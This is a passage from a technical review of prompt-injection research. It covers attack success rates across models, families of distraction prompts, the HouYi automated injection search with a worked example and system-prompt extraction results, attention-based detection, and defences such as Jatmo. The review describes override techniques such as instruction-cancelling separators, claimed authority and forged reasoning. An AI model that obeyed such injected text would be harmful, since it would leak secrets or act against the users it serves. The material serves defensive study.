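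Stronger models weren't reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on a hard science test was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, little more than half the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within the Claude family, larger models did resist attacks better. The organisers think a developer's training methods matter more than capability. These results fit that view, though 13 models is a small sample. The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning on most models to make the comparison fair, so the rates may differ in normal use.

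The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model to measure how often an attack found on one model transferred to another. The 44 attacks found on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore overestimate its safety.

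Newer models resist these attacks much better. In the rerun, 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which came out too late for the contest, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. By autumn 2026, according to Kurakin and colleagues, transferred contest attacks worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They suggest that human testing may be close to its limit, although automated attackers still succeed. Gray Swan ran further rounds of the contest through August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week public bug bounty in which people attack agents in the software that customers use.

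### Rates that developers report

Developers now publish injection rates of their own, and these vary enormously with the setting. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a graphical interface with its reasoning mode on, the results were very different:

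| Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 17.8% |
| 200 | off | 78.6% |
| 200 | on | 57.1% |

The safeguards prevented about a quarter of the breaches that a persistent attacker would otherwise have achieved. This reduction is useful, but a company could hardly rely on the safeguards to protect an agent with access to its accounts.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, while those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Kurakin and colleagues tested four versions of Gemini with the protections outside the model switched off, so their results apply to the models and not to Google's products.

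The Decoder suggested that prompt injection in browsers may have been solved, based on Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If Fable 5 had those safeguards on during the test, they made no visible difference to injection, as one would expect of filters that look for dangerous subjects.

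The browser result is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's coding test, where its attack program succeeded in most scenarios against the same model running without Anthropic's extra detectors. It is also odd that no attack had succeeded against Opus 4.6, an older model, in that model's own coding test. This is probably because the attack program had improved or the scenarios were harder, rather than because Opus 5 is the weaker model. An attack success rate of zero may mean only that the attacker in that test wasn't good enough.

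## How a distraction prompt draws a model off its task

An attacker who wants the shop's summariser to praise a rival kettle needs a payload, which states that request, and a distraction prompt, which gets the model to act on it instead of the shop's request. HouYi and *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) both call the distraction prompt the separator.

The two parts are separable. An attacker can put a new payload behind an old distraction prompt, or try ten distraction prompts on one payload. In the notation of the formal definition, with *d* for the distraction prompt, the compromised data is

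*x̃* = *x* + *d* + *s′* + *x′*

A search program can therefore hold the injected task fixed and vary only *d*. Because *d* is defined by its function, it needs no particular form. It can be a single line break, and sometimes it is empty.

### The known families

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), the source of that definition, sorted the hand-written attacks of the time by what the attacker puts in *d*. The first four rows below follow that scheme, and the last two come from later work. The cues are mostly inferences from how the attacks behave. The cue for claimed authority is the one researchers have measured most directly inside a model.

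| Family | What *d* contains | Likely cue |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | nothing | the form of an instruction, wherever it appears |
| Escape characters | line breaks or other special characters | a boundary between one piece of text and the next |
| Context ignoring | a statement that earlier instructions no longer apply | an explicit change of orders |
| Fake completion | an invented answer to the developer's task | the rhythm of a chat, where a new request follows an answer |
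| Claimed authority | a claim to be the user, an administrator or the system | who seems to be speaking |
| Step of the user's task | wording that ties the payload to the user's request | relevance to the work in hand |

An injected instruction with no added trick should be the weakest attack, and in 2023 it was. On GPT-4 it scored 0.62, against 0.65 for context ignoring, 0.66 for escape characters and 0.70 for fake completion, so the best single trick added only 0.08. The score measures how well GPT-4 performed the injected task, averaged over 49 pairings of ordinary tasks such as spam detection and summarising. A combined attack, which strings together a special character, an invented answer, another special character and an order to ignore what came before, scored highest.

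Bare instructions still work on much newer models if the payload fits its surroundings. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write payloads to suit each passage in a reading test. The payloads were advertisements, phishing links, and notices of an expired subscription or a server failure. With no distraction prompt, they succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-5, 83% on Gemini 3 Pro and 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when Ye and colleagues hid in a web page a fake user command to upload a file of secrets, five of the six models they tried, including GPT-5, obeyed at most 2% of the time. Much of the gap is probably because a request to upload secrets looks like an attack, unlike a subscription notice, though the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

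*TopicAttack* (2025), a paper on injections that work by changing the topic, describes two kinds of escape characters. Some attackers use spacing to separate the injected instruction from the data. Others insert characters that represent deletion, to suggest that the earlier text was erased, although all of it remains in the model's input.

Fake completion exploits language models' tendency to continue patterns, which they learn in pretraining. If a review contains what looks like a finished summary, the shop's task appears to be over, and a transcript would normally continue with another request. An attacker who can guess the task can write a specific answer to it, but otherwise has to use a generic statement that the task is complete.

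No family is best everywhere. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024) gives these attack success rates for indirect injection on three small open models with no defence:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 11% | 92% | 86% |
| Context ignoring | 53% | 96% | 91% |
| Escape characters | 88% | 100% | 82% |
| Fake completion | 75% | 100% | 95% |
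| Combined | 86% | 100% | 92% |

The distraction prompt accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the attack on Llama 3, but it could add little on Qwen2. On Llama 3.1, using escape characters was slightly less effective than leaving them out. A distraction prompt that worked on one model may work less well on its successor, so an attacker has a reason to search for prompts using the actual target model.

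Of the families of distraction prompts, claimed authority has the best evidence about the cue it relies on. *BASIS* (2026), a paper on a defence, includes faked system or administrator claims among its standard attacks. Ye and colleagues tested such claims by wrapping one fixed command, to upload a file, in 212 different templates, some of which declared that the text came from the user. They used their probes to measure how strongly the model represented the command itself as user text. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when this representation was weakest and 70% when it was strongest. Templates that claimed to speak for the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% on the probe's scale. The command was correctly marked as tool output, but a plain sentence claiming otherwise was often enough to outweigh the marker.

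A subtler version imitates the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Adding forged reasoning to the web-page attack raised its success rate to between 56% and 70% on all six models. In a companion test on harmful requests, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). But when the researchers kept the argument and rephrased the forgeries to sound less like the model, success fell from 61% to 10%. The models apparently responded to the style of the reasoning without checking its logic.

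In the last family, the attacker makes the payload look like part of the user's task instead of asking the model to abandon that task. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind on agents connected to GitHub, the code-hosting site. The attacker posts an issue in a public repository that reads like a genuine problem report. When a user asks the agent to resolve the issue, the steps it contains look like part of that request, and they lead the agent to copy information from private repositories into a public one.

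At the extreme, an attack contains no instructions, so a defence based on detecting them fails. Geng and colleagues also planted false statements in documents that a model consulted to answer factual questions, and the model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time. This is disinformation more than prompt injection, since nobody told the model to do anything.

### How far the SQL comparison goes

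Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, and some of these families closely resemble it. Suppose the shop has an ordinary product search with no language model. The program puts the shopper's words between quotation marks inside a database command. A shopper who types a quotation mark can end the quoted text early, and the database then reads whatever follows as a new command. An attacker who uses escape characters or fake completion is likewise trying to end one task so that another can begin.

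Databases have a proper fix, called a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder in it, and the database works out the command's structure before filling the placeholder with the shopper's words. It treats those words only as a value, so nothing the shopper types can change the command's structure.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing prompt injection too closely to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote that security professionals with a background in web applications often assume the two problems are alike and so expect a similar fix. But a language model has no separate channel for data. It only predicts the next token, and makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train a model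 to prefer some instructions or mark the data with tags, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concluded that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

The results for bare instructions support him. In SQL injection, the attacker has to get the syntax right, and an ordinary sentence typed into a search box is treated only as text. On Llama 3.1, an instruction with no separator succeeded 86% of the time, because there was no boundary for the attacker to break. For the same reason, blocking known phrases gives a developer little protection, since, as David C notes, there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

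Developers can partly separate instructions from data. Chen and colleagues' StruQ removes imitation markers from the data, much as a programmer neutralises stray quotation marks in a database query. But StruQ can't guarantee, as a database can, that the data won't be treated as instructions, because the model's response to it depends on training. "May never" is a judgement about current language models, not a proof, and it is compatible with large improvements. Recent models resist the contest attacks of 2025 far better than their predecessors did.

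David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. If the confusion is permanent, developers have to limit what the deputy can do. He recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whichever party's text it is processing, a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The shop's agent would then lose its email tool as soon as it started reading strangers' reviews. That would prevent the theft, but it would also prevent the agent from emailing the summary of reviews that the shopper wanted.

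### Where the model's attention goes

Hung and colleagues looked for the effect of a distraction prompt inside the model. Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, and each head assigns weights that determine how much every earlier token contributes to the current one. The researchers examined the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces the first token of its answer. For head *h* in layer *l*, they added up the weights that fall on the developer's instruction *I*:

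Attn^(*l*,*h*)(*I*) = Σ α_*i*^(*l*,*h*), summed over the tokens *i* in *I*

When the data was harmless, certain attention heads put a lot of weight on the original instruction. When the data contained an injection, much of that weight moved to the injected instruction. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect. It was stronger for the types of attack that succeeded more often.

Their detector, Attention Tracker, uses the effect in three steps:

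1. Generate 30 random sentences, and make a second copy of each with a simple context-ignoring attack at the end.
2. Keep only the heads that separate the two sets cleanly. The average weight on the instruction for normal sentences, minus four standard deviations, must exceed the average for attacked sentences plus four standard deviations.
3. For each new input, average the weight on the instruction over those heads. This is the focus score, and an input that scores below a threshold counts as an attack.

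Very few heads pass the second step, about 0.3% of those in Llama 3 8B. On one of two test sets, using only these heads instead of all of them raised the detector's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a random attack looks more suspicious to the detector than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing. Across five open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the detector scored 0.99 to 1.00 on the first test set and 0.97 to 0.99 on the second. Meta's Prompt-Guard, a detector trained on examples of attacks, scored 0.97 and 0.75.

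AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but a developer also has to choose a threshold. Geng and colleagues ran Attention Tracker at its default settings on a wider range of tasks. It stopped almost every attack but blocked so much harmless text that the application's average task score without attacks fell from 0.74 to 0.15. The score was 0.61 on questions about short passages but 0.02 or lower on three sets of questions about retrieved documents. Longer inputs may draw attention away from the instruction even when they contain no attack. Hung and colleagues had found that length made little difference, but they appear to have tested a narrower range of material. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so developers can't use it with a hosted model unless the provider supplies the attention scores.

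These measurements show that attention shifts during an attack, but not that the shift makes the model obey. *IterInject* (2026) tests this more directly by rerunning 28 successful attacks on an agent running Qwen3.5-27B, with the model's attention to the payload blocked in some layers. Blocking layers 31 to 47 reversed about nine of the attacks (32%), compared with four (14%) for early layers and three (11%) for late ones. These counts are too small for the exact proportions to mean much. Raising attention to the payload in the same layers also turned some failed attacks into successes. Attention in those layers seems to be one cause of obedience, but about two thirds of the attacks still succeeded with it blocked, perhaps because earlier layers had already passed on what the payload asked for. Attention also can't explain everything Ye and colleagues found, since a model may attend closely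 to a command and still treat it as information if it takes the command for outside data.

### Distractor tasks in reasoning models

A model that reasons at length before answering gives an attacker another way to distract it, which is to hand it a different problem to reason about. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, inserted unrelated problems into users' prompts, from simple arithmetic to competition mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. With each problem came a hidden instruction, for instance to choose a particular wrong option. The problem serves as the distraction prompt and the hidden instruction is the payload. For comparison, the researchers also ran ordinary injections of the older families with the same payload. This is how accuracy changed on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

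| | No attack | Arithmetic problem | Competition problem | Ordinary injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | under 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 80% | 17% | 18% | 15% |

Random guessing among four options would score 25%. DeepSeek-R1 scored under 1%, so it was following the payload and was not just distracted. In the last column, ordinary injections did as much damage without an extra problem, so it is doubtful that the problem mattered much here. Zhang and colleagues found that the difficulty of the problem was not the main factor.

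On a test of tool use, ordinary injections lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 50% to 46%, while a distractor task in the form of a programming problem lowered it to 9%. Distractor tasks also made models write far more. With a programming problem as the distractor, Qwen-3-4B's average output on an instruction-following test rose from about 2,800 tokens to 21,000, and the developer would have to pay for the extra tokens.

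Distractors also did more damage the later they appeared in the prompt. Averaged over models and tests, a distractor lowered accuracy by 60.4% at the end, 52.5% in the middle and 48.7% at the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards whatever the model read last. A simple defence in the 2024 paper on open models fits that explanation. When the developer repeated the original instruction after the data, the success rate of fake completion on Llama 3.1 dropped from 95% to 3%, although escape characters on Llama 3 still worked half the time. Among other things, search programs test whether the attacker's text works better before or after ordinary-looking input.

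More worryingly, users may not be able to tell that a model was distracted, because many products show only its final answer. In 75% of DeepSeek-R1's distracted responses, the model followed the distractor in its reasoning but gave an answer that showed no trace of it. The share was 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the responses.

Fine-tuning on examples of models ignoring distractors raised Qwen-3-8B's accuracy under attack from about 4% to 58% on the general-knowledge test, while a model derived from Llama gained only nine points. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes a model easier to distract. But their published table, as labelled, shows the opposite, with the model trained this way doing better under every distractor. Either the labels or the conclusion must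 be wrong. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

In a third sense, "distraction" refers to jailbreaks in which a user hides a harmful request inside a long, unrelated task to get past the model's safety training. These jailbreaks may not involve a developer's task for the model to abandon.

### Nine dimensions of context

The families above classify attacks by the attacker's wording. Chang and colleagues argue that wording isn't enough, because the same sentence in a document can be an injection if the user asked for a summary and a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to follow the document. So they classify the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that processes both, along nine dimensions with two categories each:

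| Dimension | First category | Second category |
|---|---|---|
| Source | untrusted by the system's policy | trusted |
| Fragmentation | one payload | several that work together |
| Visibility | visible to the user | hidden |
| Interpretability | readable as it stands | needs decoding or translation |
| Condition | always active | active only if something else holds |
| Agent's state | no lasting change | changes stored memory or settings |
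| Topic | unrelated to the user's task | related |
| Effect | changes which actions the agent takes | changes only the content of actions or answers |
| User's task | disrupted | preserved |

Each dimension was chosen because it changes what a defence has to examine. In one of their real cases, an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein got Microsoft 365 Copilot to write the requested summary and then ask whether it had been helpful. Either answer triggered a second stage, in which Copilot saved a malicious rule to its memory. A check on the summary would have found nothing wrong, and deleting the document afterwards would not have removed the rule.

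Most existing tests concentrate on the first category in the rows from fragmentation to agent's state. In the nine benchmarks that Chang and colleagues examined, 19 of the 144 possible pairs of categories never occurred together in one attack. Even a large benchmark can lack variety. One contains 208,095 distinct attacks, all built around four scenarios.

They then took 40 cases from AgentDojo, none of which had succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna, and had a language model rewrite them. In the new versions, the payload was related to the user's task, depended on a condition, and changed only the content of an action or answer. Seven of the 40 rewritten cases (17.5%) succeeded. CaMeL, which separates planning actions from reading untrusted data, reduced this to one, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its users' tasks. PromptArmor, which has a language model find and remove injected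 instructions, let three through and preserved 90% of the tasks.

The sample is small, and since the researchers started from cases with no successes, the rate could only go up. They also changed three properties at once, and the rewriting could alter the user's task as well as the payload, so it isn't clear which change raised it. But the agent's perfect score on the original 40 overstated its resistance.

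## How HouYi searches for injections in commercial applications

HouYi is a program that writes prompt injections, tries them on an application whose internals it cannot see, and revises the ones that fail. Liu and colleagues built it in 2023 after finding that existing attacks had little success against commercial products.

### Ten applications that resisted the known attacks

The researchers took ten applications from SuperTools, an online directory of popular AI products, choosing two from each of five categories: chatbots, writing assistants, code assistants, business analysis and creative generation. They tried three families of attack on each application: a bare instruction, escape characters, and a statement that earlier instructions no longer applied. The three payloads were harmless instructions to print "hello world", name the capital of the USA, and repeat the application's own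 prompt. They ran every combination five times.

Of the 90 combinations of application, attack and payload, 13 worked at least once. Twelve of these were on the two chatbots, which printed the greeting and named the capital every time. Liu and colleagues gave these successes little weight because chatbots are meant to answer questions. The other success was on a web-design assistant, which produced a fragment of a web page containing "hello world". That is also close to its normal function. The request to repeat the prompt never worked.

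This seems odd because bare models often obeyed an injected instruction without any trick. Much of the difference probably comes from the software around the model, and Liu and colleagues offer three explanations of this kind.

Some applications treat whatever the user types as data to analyse. DecisionAI, an alias for a decision-making assistant, takes any text as a decision to weigh up. Its rephrasing step removed the attackers' line breaks and then analysed what was left. Other applications, told to ignore their earlier prompts, wrote about the word "ignore". The models usually behaved this way, but nothing enforced it as a parameterised database query would, and HouYi later broke into DecisionAI.

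Format rules also interfered with attacks, because the web-design assistant displays only output in the form it expects. When the researchers added a request to put the answer inside angle brackets, an attack that had failed appeared able to succeed. The model may have been following the injected instructions all along while the front end discarded the output.

Injections can also fail because many applications work in several steps, each with a time limit. A tutoring application, for example, may first clarify a question and then solve it. If the payload makes the model write at length, the step can time out before the application shows any output. DecisionAI once stalled on an injection, returned a server error and charged a credit for the analysis.

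Only the first explanation concerns whether the model obeys the injected instructions. Under the other two, the model may well have obeyed without anyone seeing the result. That hinders an attacker who wants to read an answer, but it would offer little protection if an agent had already sent an email on the attacker's instructions.

### Framework, separator and disruptor

A HouYi injection consists of a framework (ordinary-looking input), a separator (the distraction prompt), and a disruptor (the payload). Liu and colleagues exclude attacks that plant text in outside sources, so every attack they study is a direct injection by the application's user. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) later adapted these three parts for attacks on models that grade text.

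HouYi begins by working out what the application does. It takes example questions from the product's documentation, sends them to the application, and records the questions and answers in a document. A language model then reads the document and describes the application's purpose, the kind of question it expects, and any format its inputs and outputs follow. The description may be wrong in places, but it only has to be good enough for writing the next parts.

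For the framework, the program favours questions that produce short answers that vary little each time. Both preferences follow from the pilot study. Long answers leave fewer tokens and less time for the payload.

The separator is the part that Liu and colleagues consider new. They argue that a generic order to ignore the previous context is too weak against a long, specific prompt, and that a separator should be built from the context it has to close off. HouYi has three strategies for this:

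- **Syntax.** The separator consists of line breaks or other special characters.
- **Language switching.** The framework and separator are in one language and the disruptor is in another, on the theory that a change of language makes a natural break.
- **Semantic.** The separator refers to the application's actual task. It may ask for an explanation of the result just produced, as though the task were finished. It may name the particular task to disregard. Or it may present the payload as a further job to do once the first is complete.

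For each strategy, HouYi gives a language model the inferred context and a description of the strategy, and the model writes a separator that fits both.

The disruptor states the attacker's goal. To get around the obstacles found in the pilot, it also specifies the application's usual output format and limits the output's length. An attacker who wants a long text can request it twenty words at a time.

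The injection that worked on DecisionAI opens with a question in German about whether to do a doctorate, followed by line breaks and a German sentence that cancels the earlier instruction. The payload, in English, asks for the answer as three advantages, the format in which DecisionAI displays its analysis. *SoK* (2026), a survey that breaks injections down into standard building blocks, identifies four in this one: a section separator, a cancelled instruction, a change of language and a forced output format. The survey excludes HouYi's context inference and feedback loop because it considers them a way of searching for attacks, not constructing them.

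### The search loop

The published algorithm is short. In plain steps:

1. Start with an empty framework, an empty separator, and a test question that has a brief, known answer.
2. Join the three parts and send them to the application.
3. Have GPT-3.5 judge from the response whether the injection worked.
4. If it worked, save the whole prompt. Keep the framework and separator, and replace the disruptor with the one for the next goal.
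5. If it failed, keep the disruptor. Pick a new framework at random from the example inputs that the application answered properly, move to another separator strategy, and have a language model write a new separator.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no goals are left, then return the saved prompts.

Suppose a shopper runs this on the shop's review summariser, on a page that sells shoes. HouYi first sends ordinary questions and infers that the application answers them from reviews, in three sentences. With the capital of France as the test question, the search might then go like this:

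| Round | Framework | Separator | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | The reviews do not mention France. | failure |
| 2 | Do the shoes run small? | line breaks | three sentences on sizing | failure |
| 3 | Are they waterproof? | a change of language | three sentences on rain | failure |
| 4 | Do the soles last? | the test question as a further job | two sentences on soles, then "Paris" | success |

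In round 5, the program would keep the framework and separator from round 4 and replace the test question with a real goal, such as getting the summariser to reveal its instructions. If that failed, it would go back to trying new frameworks and separators.

The algorithm carries only the verdict from one round to the next. If the summariser had replied in round 3 that it was not allowed to discuss capitals, a person would have seen that the question had got through, but the algorithm would treat this like any other failure. In their prose, Liu and colleagues say that the judge also considers relevance and format and that the results guide changes to the parts, but the pseudocode has no step for that. It also has no limit on the number of rounds, so it would run forever if every attempt failed. Liu and colleagues do not report how many queries the search needed for each application, so it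 is hard to say how many an attacker would need.

According to the README for the released code (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), when a payload requests a sorting program, the code pastes the application's response into a prompt with the question of whether it contains such a program, and looks for "YES" in the judge's answer. The application's response could in principle contain text that misleads the judge, which is the same weakness that HouYi exploits. For the published results, people checked every success by hand.

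The README also has a log of a demonstration on a simple English-to-French translator. The framework asks how to say "good morning", the separator is a sentence in German, and the payload asks for the sorting program. The translator gave the French greeting and then wrote the program. The German sentence mistakenly tells the model to pay attention to the previous question, whereas the usual version tells it to ignore that question. One run proves little, but it suggests that a separator can work even if its literal instruction doesn't make sense, perhaps because the change of language or the fresh request is enough. This run would not count as a success under the formal definition, which requires the model to do the injected task instead of the developer's, because the translator did both.

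### Results on 36 applications

For the main evaluation, Liu and colleagues added 26 applications from the same directory to the original ten. They set five goals: reveal the preset prompt, write a sorting program, add a taunt to the end of the response, write a spam email, and persuade users to give their age. They ran each injection five times. They counted an application as vulnerable if an injection achieved any goal even once, but did not count server errors.

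By this test, 31 of the 36 applications (86%) were vulnerable. If the test had required every goal that applied to the product to work in all five runs, 27 applications (75%) would still have counted as vulnerable.

Eight of the ten applications from the pilot were among the 31. This is the best evidence that HouYi improved on the pilot's attacks, because the targets were the same. But the improvement is smaller than it looks, because two of the eight were the chatbots whose answers the researchers had earlier discounted. The same doubt applies to at least two of the applications that were not in the pilot, which offer open-ended conversation, so writing a sorting program is hardly off task for them. Whether that counts as an injection depends on what the developers meant to allow, and the researchers could not see the developers' prompts.

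Revealing the prompt is a clearer breach, and HouYi achieved it on 13 applications. Liu and colleagues marked the goal as not applicable for the other 18. Some of these seemed to have no conventional preset prompt, including a product that answers questions about documents the user uploads. An attacker with only black-box access can't tell a real prompt from one the model has made up, so the researchers asked the vendors. Ten vendors confirmed vulnerabilities, including nine whose products had appeared to reveal their prompts.

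One was Writesonic, a writing assistant with more than 200,000 active users. Its leaked prompt told the chatbot to keep a positive bias towards the company and to recommend the company's products in any comparison. The researchers used the prompt to build a copy of the chatbot, which gave similar answers to the original. Their example question, again about the capital of the USA, is weak evidence because almost any two chatbots would answer it alike, but the developers confirmed the leak. Notion, whose workspace software had over 20 million users, also confirmed a vulnerability.

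Five applications resisted HouYi. According to Liu and colleagues, three of them ran on models specialised for tasks such as writing stories. A fourth, a learning game, parsed, refined and reformatted the model's output several times before showing it. The fifth, a meditation guide, turned the model's text into speech. These explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results, and nobody tested them, for example by running one of the resistant applications on a general-purpose model.

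Some of the partial failures had more mundane causes. A trip planner and a content generator did not handle errors from their model supplier properly, so an attack that used too many tokens produced an error message instead of the attacker's answer. DecisionAI and a mind-mapping tool had limits on length and format, and the goals that needed longer answers worked only once in five runs. The poor error handling and the design limits gave some protection, but all four applications still counted as vulnerable.

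#### The cost of unpaid use

Liu and colleagues estimated that abuse of Parea, a free tool that improves people's prompts, could cost its developers $259.20 a day. They assumed that attackers would push 90,000 tokens a minute through the application, and that the developers paid $0.002 for every thousand tokens, the price of GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time:

90 × $0.002 × 1,440 minutes = $259.20

The 90,000-token figure comes from OpenAI's page on rate limits. The estimate is therefore closer to an upper bound than a forecast, since it assumes that attackers use the whole allowance around the clock, leaving none for legitimate users, and that nobody at Parea notices.

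The paper also mentions possible losses in the millions of dollars. If all 31 applications lost $259.20 every day, the total would be about $2.9 million a year, so this larger claim depends on the same extreme assumption holding for every application at once. Parea's developers acknowledged the vulnerability and said they were working on it.

### Which separators mattered

Liu and colleagues measured how much each separator strategy contributed by running an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see their effect. They made three reduced versions of HouYi, each limited to one strategy, and ran each version five times on every application.

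The syntax-only version found the fewest vulnerable applications. Some products may have filtered out special characters or told the model to ignore them, and others treated the text after a line break as more user input. The semantic version found the most of the three. Language switching ranked second, but it exploited one application that neither of the others could. The full program found more than any reduced version.

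That last result follows partly from the comparison's design, because a program that can use three strategies will usually find at least as much as one limited to a single strategy, even if combining them does nothing. The researchers report that the best injections used all three together, though the one against DecisionAI combined only line breaks and a change of language. They don't separate the benefit of combining strategies from the benefit of having more of them to try.

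A bigger gap is that the ablation covers only the separator. Two of the three obstacles in the pilot were format rules and time limits, which HouYi handles with short frameworks and carefully formatted payloads. These may account for much of the improvement over the older attacks, and a plain separator with a well-formatted payload might have done nearly as well. The web-design assistant, where angle brackets seemed to make the difference, is slight evidence for this.

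### Whether HouYi is a genetic algorithm

Later users often describe HouYi as a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidates, scores them, combines the best ones and makes random changes. The security company Mindgard describes it this way in its documentation, and so does *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (Suri and McCrae, 2025), which retested HouYi two years later.

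The algorithm in the 2023 paper does none of this. It holds one candidate at a time and discards the framework and separator after a failure. A genetic algorithm needs a score for near misses, but the published algorithm records only success or failure. The README doesn't mention a population or mutation, and its demonstration log, from May 2023, is consistent with the paper's simpler algorithm.

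The most likely explanation is that the two descriptions fit different versions of the code. The open-source software index ecosyste.ms dates the repository to August 2023, two months after the paper, and the latest change it records is from September 2024. However, Suri and McCrae are not a strong source on the original, since they also credit HouYi with high success rates on Vicuna and Llama 2, two open models that do not appear in the 2023 results.

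The 86% figure comes from a program that works through a short list of strategies and uses a language model to fill in the wording. It doesn't measure how well an evolutionary search would do.

The README has another problem for people who reuse its code. As printed, its simulated copy of Writesonic's chatbot assembles the full prompt, with the developer's instructions and the attack, but sends the model only the attack. A success against this copy would show only that the model follows a request when it has no developer instructions. The separate example that connects to the real Writesonic does not have this problem.

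### Six defences, without figures

Liu and colleagues also tried HouYi against six defences that developers were using at the time:

- a warning to the model about the text that follows
- the developer's instructions placed after the user's input instead of before it
- a random string of characters on either side of the input
- the instructions repeated on both sides of the input
- XML tags around the input
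- a second language model that looks for hostile prompts

The HouYi paper concludes, from manual inspection, that HouYi can get around all the defences it considers. It gives no success rates, no number of attempts, and no comparison with the same applications undefended. The defences may have made no difference, or each may have stopped HouYi 95 times in 100. Other evidence suggests that some of these measures help against fixed attacks. For instance, repeating the instruction after the data nearly stopped fake completion on Llama 3.1.

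*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how long defences held under attack, which the HouYi test does not. Its automated black-box attacker ran campaigns of 500 rounds and eventually obtained complete disclosure from all nine configurations. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own behaviour held for 247 to 277 rounds before failing. They would have looked secure in a 200-round test and useless in a report that gave only the final outcome.

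Filtering the output worked much better, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for protecting secrets, because a program can search an answer for text that must never leave the application. It is less clear how a filter would recognise a summary that recommends the wrong product.

All of HouYi's targets date from 2023, and Liu and colleagues warn that their findings may not stay reproducible as models and protections change, so the 86% should not be read as the rate for products on sale today. Fixed attacks from older tests often fail on recent models, but HouYi generates new separators for each application. This makes it closer to the AgentDojo cases that Chang and colleagues rewrote, which succeeded as often against SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injection, as against the undefended agent. A developer could also replace GPT-3.5 in HouYi's loop with a much stronger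 model, so the rate today could be higher or lower than 86%.

### Models that know only one task

Three of the five applications that resisted HouYi reportedly used specialised models. Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) later used specialisation as a deliberate defence in *Jatmo*. They reasoned that a model learns to follow instructions during the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, so a base model fine-tuned only on a single task should never learn to look for instructions in its input.

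An ordinary application sends a general model *M* the developer's prompt *P* joined to the data *D*, and uses the answer *M*(*P* + *D*). Jatmo replaces this with *F*(*D*), where *F* is a model that performs only the task in *P*. The developer makes *F* in three steps:

1. Collect harmless examples of the data, such as sets of genuine reviews.
2. Have a general model, the teacher, produce an answer *R* = *M*(*P* + *D*) for each example. The teacher is itself open to injection, but at this stage no attacker has touched the data.
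3. Fine-tune a base model on the pairs of *D* and *R*.

When *F* runs, its input contains no developer instruction. Piet and colleagues took the idea from parameterised queries, although the separation depends on training, as in StruQ. A developer without examples can generate them with GPT-4. For summarising product reviews, ten real examples were enough to match the teacher's quality.

They tested Jatmo on seven tasks, with OpenAI's davinci-002 as the base model and GPT-3.5 Turbo as both teacher and comparison. For each task they used 13 injections, ten from a public contest and three written by hand, and placed each at the start, middle or end of the data. For each position, they report the success rate of the most effective injection. One task was the summariser's own:

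| Summarising reviews | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% | 93% | 100% |
| Jatmo model | 0% | 0% | 2% |

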